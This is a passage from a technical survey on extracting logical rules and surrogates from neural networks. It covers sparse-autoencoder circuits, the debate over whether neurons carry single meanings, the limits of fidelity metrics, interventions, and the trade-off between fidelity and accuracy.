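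The method first ranks the atoms by how much more often they are true in one class than in the other. This difference is the distance between the atom's purity and 1, so the ranking closely resembles NeuroLogic's. The method then builds a *Boolean circuit* from the best atoms. Each gate joins two values with "and", "or" or XOR, and negations don't count towards the circuit's size. A single XOR gate therefore replaces a DNF with four literals.

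One way to build the circuit is to compile it from an ordinary classifier:

1. Train a classifier that adds up weights for the true atoms and compares the total with a threshold.
2. Round the weights to whole numbers.
3. Use software for designing computer chips to turn the calculation into an exactly equivalent circuit.
4. Replace the least useful gates with a constant or one of their inputs, checking accuracy on held-out examples, until the circuit is small enough.

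Spanioli and David also searched for formulas directly and trained networks made of adjustable gates. With a limit of five gates, direct search had the highest average accuracy at 80.49%, compared with 78.48% for compiling and 78.42% for training.

| Classifier | Part of the model it can use | Size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search, up to 5 gates | All layers and words | 3.5 gates on average | 80.49% |
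| Direct search, up to 10 gates | All layers and words | Up to 10 gates | 80.77% |
| Direct search, up to 5 gates | Last word, layer 20 | Up to 5 gates | 74.02% |
| Compiled circuit before pruning | Last word, layer 20 | 6,157 gates on average | 79.17% |
| Weighted sum of autoencoder features | Last word, layer 20 | 265 features on average | 81.66% |
| Best classifier on raw activations | Last word, layer 20 | No readable rule | 83.84% |

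The small circuits come within 1.2 points of the weighted sum only because they can choose atoms from the whole model. When both use the same layer and word, the circuits are 7.6 points behind. The logical form itself lowers accuracy very little, since other types of classifier reached between 80.39% and 80.61% with the same few atoms.

Results also depend on the task. On 13 tasks about a text's content, such as recognising spam, the circuits beat the weighted sum by 2.6 points on average. On 11 tasks about relationships, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, they trailed it by 5.6 points. The ranking may contribute to this gap because it evaluates atoms one at a time, as a greedy tree does.

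These circuits predict the true labels of texts, not Gemma's answers. They show that a few features contain the information needed for a task, but not that Gemma uses those features as the circuits do.

Reading a circuit also requires knowing what its features mean. Spanioli and David rely on descriptions written by language models, which they warn are sometimes vague or wrong. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested such descriptions before using them. A language model read each description and predicted how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 texts. The researchers kept a feature only if the predicted and actual rankings of the texts correlated at 0.7 or higher.

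They then used the remaining features to detect AI-written text, combining them in a weighted sum instead of a logical formula. On three sets of texts from new sources, this filter reduced the AUC by at most 0.8 points when the autoencoders had received extra training on similar texts, and by 2.2 to 6.0 points with standard autoencoders. Requiring atoms that people can understand may therefore lower accuracy only slightly if the features suit the task.

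### Does one unit stand for one idea?

Researchers use autoencoders largely because they think single units mix unrelated concepts. For example, one unit in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to the theory of *superposition*, a network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units, so that each of these units helps represent several concepts.

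Nick Cammarata, who helped to popularise this example, now rejects the usual interpretation. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata argues that the unit detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes suppress it. The formula "cat or car" would miss the foxes and pool tables, so the single concept "V shape" is shorter and more faithful. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarifies that the unit still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

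Cammarata suggests that many apparent mixtures arise as a unit's original meaning branches out. One language unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata looked at each unit's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main role, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

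Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with autoencoder features. Autoencoder features are also subject to *feature absorption*, in which a general feature, such as one for words that begin with a certain letter, stays inactive on some of those words because a more specific feature is active instead. An atom built from the general feature then has hidden exceptions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that absorption happens more often as autoencoders become wider and sparser.

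Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Cammarata about how much has changed. According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* in IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. The percentages depend heavily on that definition. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 units sampled from GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7% of the model's units in 2023. The model has not changed since then, so the difference must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Mowshowitz notes that the two figures are not directly comparable.

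For rule extraction, the dispute is partly about thresholds. A unit with one main role and some weaker secondary ones may give an atom with a single meaning at a high threshold and a mixed one at a low threshold. Mu and Andreas's figure of 31% for mixed units is also uncertain, because some of those units might have a single meaning that nobody has noticed, as the cat and car unit did.

Even if every unit had only one meaning, many units could share the same idea, so a rule about one of them could miss much of what the network has learned. The purest unit in layer 1 of the emotion classifier has a purity of 1.23, barely higher than an unrelated unit's. Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a unit, because it may do something quite different in combination with others. A clause is such a combination, so we may not be able to work out what it means from the usual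 meanings of its atoms.

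## What short rules lose of the network's behaviour

Extracted rules can misrepresent a network in four ways:

- They disagree with the network on ordinary test examples.
- They match it on ordinary examples but not on unusual ones, such as patients from another region.
- They give the same outputs for different reasons.
- They leave out rare cases that take too many literals to describe.

Fidelity on a test set measures only how often the rules agree with the network on ordinary examples. Rules that score close to 100% can still have any of the other losses, and even a moderate score is easy to misread.

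### What fidelity implies about accuracy

Let a be the network's accuracy, f the fidelity of the rules, and u the share of inputs on which the network is right and the rules agree with it. With two classes, each input falls into one of four cases. The last column gives the share of inputs in each case for the rules that ECLAIRE extracted from the MAGIC network.

| Network | Output of the rules | Rules | Share of inputs | ECLAIRE on MAGIC |
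|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same | Right | u | 79.15% |
| Right | Different | Wrong | a − u | 7.15% |
| Wrong | Same | Wrong | f − u | 8.25% |
| Wrong | Different | Right | 1 − a − f + u | 5.45% |

Adding the two shares where the rules are right gives

accuracy of the rules = 1 − a − f + 2u

No share can be negative, so u is at least a + f − 1 and at most the smaller of a and f. Putting these two values into the formula shows that, if a + f is at least 1, the accuracy of the rules lies between

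a + f − 1 and 1 − |a − f|

On MAGIC, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report a network accuracy of a = 0.863 and a fidelity of f = 0.874, so the rules' accuracy could be anywhere from 0.737 to 0.989. The width of this range is twice the network's error rate or twice the rate at which the rules disagree with the network, whichever is smaller. Fidelity is therefore a poor guide to the rules' accuracy unless the network is nearly always right or the rules nearly always agree with it. The same limits hold for more than two classes, but the formula for the exact accuracy does not, because the rules and the network can then give different wrong answers.

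The actual accuracy of the rules was 0.846, so u is 0.7915, which gives the shares in the table. The rules matched the network on 92% of the inputs it classified correctly, but on only 60% of its mistakes. Someone who used the rules to find the network's mistakes would miss two in five of them, and could not tell this from the overall fidelity of 87.4%.

The rules' fidelity and accuracy also limit how accurate the network can be. On the FICO credit data, CGXplain's rules have a fidelity of 92.4% and an accuracy of 71.4%, so the network's accuracy must be between 63.8% and 79.0%. Hemker and colleagues report just over 70%. Column generation trained on the true labels, without a network, reached 70.6%, so the network may be weak because the data do not allow much better predictions.

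### When one class is much more common

On MB-HIST, a rule with no literals, which always gives the more common diagnosis, is 91.3% accurate. It is more accurate than all seven rule sets that Hemker and colleagues compared. Six of those were between 87.9% and 91.1% accurate, and the other was 79.9% accurate.

Fidelity has the same weakness. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it by comparing the fidelity f with the agreement c that one would expect by chance:

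κ = (f − c) / (1 − c)

Similar fidelity scores can reflect very different levels of agreement beyond chance. Kappa measures this, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the MB-HIST network and the rules each give the rarer diagnosis for 8.7% of patients, they would agree by chance on 0.913² + 0.087², or 84.1%, of patients. ECLAIRE's fidelity of 89.4% then gives a kappa of about 0.33. On XOR, where the classes are almost equally common, chance agreement is about 50%, so a fidelity of 91.4% gives a kappa of 0.83.

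Under the same assumption, the empty rule would agree with the MB-HIST network on 91.3% of patients, more than ECLAIRE's or CGXplain's rules do, although its kappa would be 0. A simple safeguard is to report fidelity separately for each class. However, if a fifth of the roughly 1,700 patients are held back for testing, only about 29 will have the rarer type of tumour, so the fidelity for that class will be imprecise.

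### Rare cases

A penalty on rule size first removes the clauses that cover rare cases. With λ = 0.002 per literal, a clause with three literals adds 0.006 to the penalty, so the search drops it if it corrects only 0.5% of inputs. The search would keep a clause of the same length that corrects 20% of inputs until λ reached about 0.067.

If the network has ten such exceptions, the search drops all ten, and fidelity falls by five percentage points. A single omission is hard to notice. With a fifth of the MB-ER patients held back for testing, 0.5% is about two patients, and a change of 0.5 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.9 points between runs in the fidelity of CGXplain's rules on this task.

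The most important case may be a rare one. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, cite earlier medical research in which a readable model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are unlikely to die. Experts recognised that this relationship would not hold elsewhere. If a network had learned the same thing from data with few asthma patients, a short surrogate would probably omit the clause that a doctor most needed to see.

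One remedy is to extract a separate formula for the inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree. If they disagree on 5% of inputs, an exception that covers 0.5% of all inputs accounts for a tenth of the disagreements. If the search gives disagreements and agreements equal total weight, describing this exception would reduce its error by 0.05, far more than the penalty of 0.006.

### Do the rules use the same inputs?

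*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes *external* fidelity, which is agreement on outputs, from *internal* fidelity, which is agreement on how the models reach those outputs. The usual test of internal fidelity compares which inputs most affect each model's outputs.

Hemker and colleagues rank the inputs by their importance in the rules, and again by their importance to the network. The second ranking combines the results of SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an individual output. They then calculate the *ranked-biased overlap* of the two lists:

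overlap = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

A_d is the share of inputs that the top d places of both lists have in common, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight falls further down the lists. If two long lists are identical except that the top two inputs are swapped, A₁ is 0 and every later A_d is 1, so the overlap is p. The same swap can therefore score 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the choice of p. The score also depends on the length of the lists. With ten inputs and p = 0.9, even identical lists score only 0.65, so scores from datasets with different numbers of inputs are hard to compare.

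On all five datasets, the input rankings from CGXplain's rules overlapped with the network's 10–20% more than those from ECLAIRE's rules did. This favours CGXplain, but two formulas can rank the inputs identically and still combine them differently. For example, "x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5" and "x₁ > 0.5 or x₂ > 0.5" both give the two inputs equal importance.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also describes a test based on *counterfactuals*, which are small changes to an input that would change the output. For example, the XOR network that wrongly cuts the first input at 0.6 and the surrogate that cuts it at 0.5 both give "true" at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.1. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 is enough to change the network's output, but the surrogate's output changes only when x₁ is lowered by 0.2. Comparing these changes therefore reveals the wrong threshold even though the outputs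 agree at this point.

Correlated inputs make these tests more necessary but less reliable. Suppose again that x₃ nearly always equals x₁, and that the network uses x₁ while the rules use x₃. Changing x₁ alone can show that the network depends on it, but this creates combinations that hardly ever occur, for which the network's outputs may be arbitrary. Keeping the combinations realistic means changing x₃ as well, which may make both inputs look important. The rankings can then overlap even though the rules use the wrong input.

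A low overlap is also ambiguous. If the network averages x₁ and x₃, a short formula will usually keep only one of them, which will barely affect its outputs as long as the two inputs vary together.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used a readable rule set in place of the network, so they knew exactly which rules and inputs an explanation should contain and did not have to estimate importance. They trained the rule set on one group of defendants to predict who would commit new crimes on bail, then extracted rules from its outputs for another group. On average, an existing method, MUSE, recovered about 4.4 of the original rules and 11.8 of the inputs, while the best version of their own method recovered about 6.3 rules and 16.2 inputs. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of rankings, but a method that works on a rule set may do less well on a real network, because there may be no short rule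 set that matches the network's behaviour.

### New groups of people

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose ROPE, a method that looks for explanations that remain faithful when the inputs change. It applies several small changes to each training example and counts a rule as wrong if any of them leads the network to give a different class. They tested it on networks that predict new crimes on bail, on-time graduation from school, and diabetes. Each dataset came from two places, such as two states or counties. They extracted the rules using the data from one place and measured fidelity on both.

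| Method | Bail: same group | Other group | School: same group | Other group | Health: same group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75% | 59% | 66% | 51% | 79% | 61% |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64% | 61% | 65% | 63% | 73% | 69% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82% | 77% | 73% | 71% | 84% | 78% |

MUSE's rules lost 15 to 18 points when the population changed. Their 51% agreement in the second school district is barely better than chance if the two classes are about equally common.

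Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that robustness does not reduce fidelity on the original group, but this is true only when ROPE uses several rule sets, one for each cluster of similar people. A single robust rule set was less faithful than MUSE's on the original group in all three tasks. On the bail data, its fidelity was 11 points lower than MUSE's on the original group and two points higher on the new group.

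A surrogate's fidelity can also stay the same while its usefulness changes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict Californian house prices on data from the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a linear formula to its predictions. The formula reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions for middle incomes and for the highest 10%. But it predicted actual prices less accurately than the network for middle incomes and more accurately for the highest 10%. For the lowest 10% of incomes, the formula's fidelity fell to 29%.

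A fidelity score is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs used to measure it. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines fidelity as the probability that the tree and the classifier agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution. Given enough examples from any distribution, the method can guarantee a chosen fidelity with high probability, but only for new inputs from the same distribution.

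### New kinds of problem

A bigger change is to give the network problems with a structure it has never seen. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small transformers that had learned to close brackets in the right order. The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten levels deep. The transformers were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets, but only about 75% accurate on sequences with deeper nesting.

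The researchers then simplified the part of the transformer that determines which earlier bracket to attend to. In one version, they reduced the vectors used here from 32 numbers to as few as four. In another, they clustered the vectors and replaced each with the centre of its cluster, a technique others had long used to extract rules from networks that read sequences.

With four numbers per vector, the simplified model gave the same answers as the original transformer on nearly 100% of familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it often gave different answers, although the transformer was still almost always right. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated the transformer's accuracy on new arrangements.

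A third simplification, which made the transformer attend only to the bracket with the highest score, had the opposite effect. The simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. It was closer to the ideal way of matching brackets, so it did not show the original's weakness there.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors keep broad features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. The broad features are enough for familiar sequences, but new problems can require a feature that varies little in the familiar data. Similarly, a clause that covers few training examples can still describe an important part of what the network does.

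They found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to complete Java code. The original and simplified models agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, even though the comparison included only cases that the original got right. The largest gap came from simplifying one attention head that helps copy words from earlier in the code, which reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no noticeable gap, so unfamiliar input does not always expose a difference.

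These were small models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Still, *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) found a related effect in the language models GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. It tested sparse autoencoders, whose features can serve as atoms, and similar tools called transcoders. Their faithfulness fell least on text from a different period, and more on text about different subjects or text designed to mislead. The paper proves that this loss is at most a constant times the change in the activations' second moments, which are the average products of pairs of activations. This suggests a warning sign that needs no labelled data. If these averages change a lot, the old features may no longer describe the model well.

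### Intervening on hidden units

Comparing outputs cannot show whether a network uses a hidden unit in the way a rule describes. An *interchange intervention* tests this more directly by replacing the unit's activation with one recorded on a different input. Suppose unit h stands for "x₁ > 0.5" in a rule for XOR. With x₁ and x₂ both at 0.2, the network gives "false". A researcher can run the network again with x₁ at 0.9, record the activation of h, and insert it into the original run. If the network relies on h for this condition, its output should change to "true".

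If the output stays the same, the interpretation of h may still be right, because other units may carry the same information. But the rule then leaves out part of the mechanism.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, made an intervention part of their definition of a faithful surrogate. They studied models that receive a table with labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. A simple rule counts as faithful if it meets four conditions:

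1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Cohen's kappa between its outputs and the model's is at least 0.8.
4. It still holds when an intervention preserves only the components that the rule mentions.

The models had nearly the same accuracy, between 85.4% and 86.4% on average over 49 datasets, but followed different rules. TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a vote among the labelled rows, giving more weight to the rows it attends to most in layer 9. Making it attend to all rows equally in that layer reduced its accuracy from 87% to 49%, about what it would get by always choosing the most common class. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averages the rows of each class and chooses the class with the nearest average. Applying this rule to TabPFNv2's internal representations gave an accuracy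 33 points below TabPFNv2's own.

All four conditions held on 40 of the 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and on 43 for TabICLv2. The voting rule for a third model, Mitra, did not qualify because it was 4.5 points less accurate than the model on average. In another of the paper's comparisons, though, the voting rule for TabPFNv2 is 5.0 points less accurate than its model, so on average it would miss the same accuracy limit. Biloš and colleagues caution that the rules describe the models' behaviour, not their internal computation. The interventions show that certain components are necessary, but other components may contribute too.

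Interventions can also mislead. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that replacing part of a layer's activations can create an "interpretability illusion", in which a wrong explanation seems to pass the test. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even reasonable explanations count as illusions under that definition, and that the practical examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Both sides accept that the outcome depends on which activations a researcher replaces and on which examples. Choosing the interventions before seeing the results and testing them on new examples is safer.

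Many users cannot intervene because they have access only to a model's outputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. It separates agreement on predictions, on which parts of the input matter, and on internal mechanisms. Outsiders can test the first two using only the probabilities that the models assign to words, if the provider reveals them. Testing the third requires access to the models' internals.

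### Fidelity or accuracy?

Zhou advised judging rules by fidelity alone when they explain a network, and by accuracy alone when they replace it. A single additional test example that the network gets wrong is enough to make the two measures conflict, because the rules lose accuracy if they copy the network's answer and fidelity if they correct it.

The limits derived earlier show how severe the conflict is. They imply that

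fidelity + accuracy of the rules ≤ 1 + accuracy of the network

For the MAGIC network, the sum of accuracy and fidelity can be at most 1.863, but for ECLAIRE's rules it is only 1.720. The difference comes from the 7.15% of inputs on which the network is right and the rules are wrong. Correcting the rules there would improve both measures. Accuracy and fidelity do conflict on inputs the network gets wrong, but many published rule sets could still improve on both.

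Choosing the wrong measure can lead to a worse formula. In another of Eshbaugh's tests, a linear formula reproduced 92% of the variation in a network's predictions of medical costs, but explained only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs explained 78%, and the network 87%. Someone who wanted a readable replacement for the network would have done better to fit a formula directly to the costs. The 11-point gap between the two formulas is surprisingly large. If the network's errors had been unrelated to the inputs, both fits should have given almost the same formula, so this network probably had systematic errors that the first formula copied.

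*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) treats perfect fidelity as undesirable, because a network that always agrees with a small tree has no advantage over it. The trees in its experiments agreed with their networks on 89% of examples on average, which lets the networks handle difficult cases in more complicated ways. This is sensible when designing a network, but it means the tree explains the network worst on the difficult cases, where people may most want an explanation.

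Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees with Zhou that there is no sensible compromise between the two aims, and extends the argument to systems that act repeatedly, such as a program that drives a car. In these systems, a single disagreement can lead the surrogate and the original into different situations. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 99.9% of decisions has a 63% chance of disagreeing at least once in 1,000 decisions, if disagreements are independent. In one of Bewley's experiments, the largest decision trees copied a driving program with over 99.9% accuracy on test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

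Fidelity can mean agreement in the situations the original program encounters, in those the surrogate encounters, or in a few especially important ones, such as near-collisions. Bewley recommends the first as the default for explaining the original program. If the surrogate will drive the car itself, the relevant measure is how well it drives.
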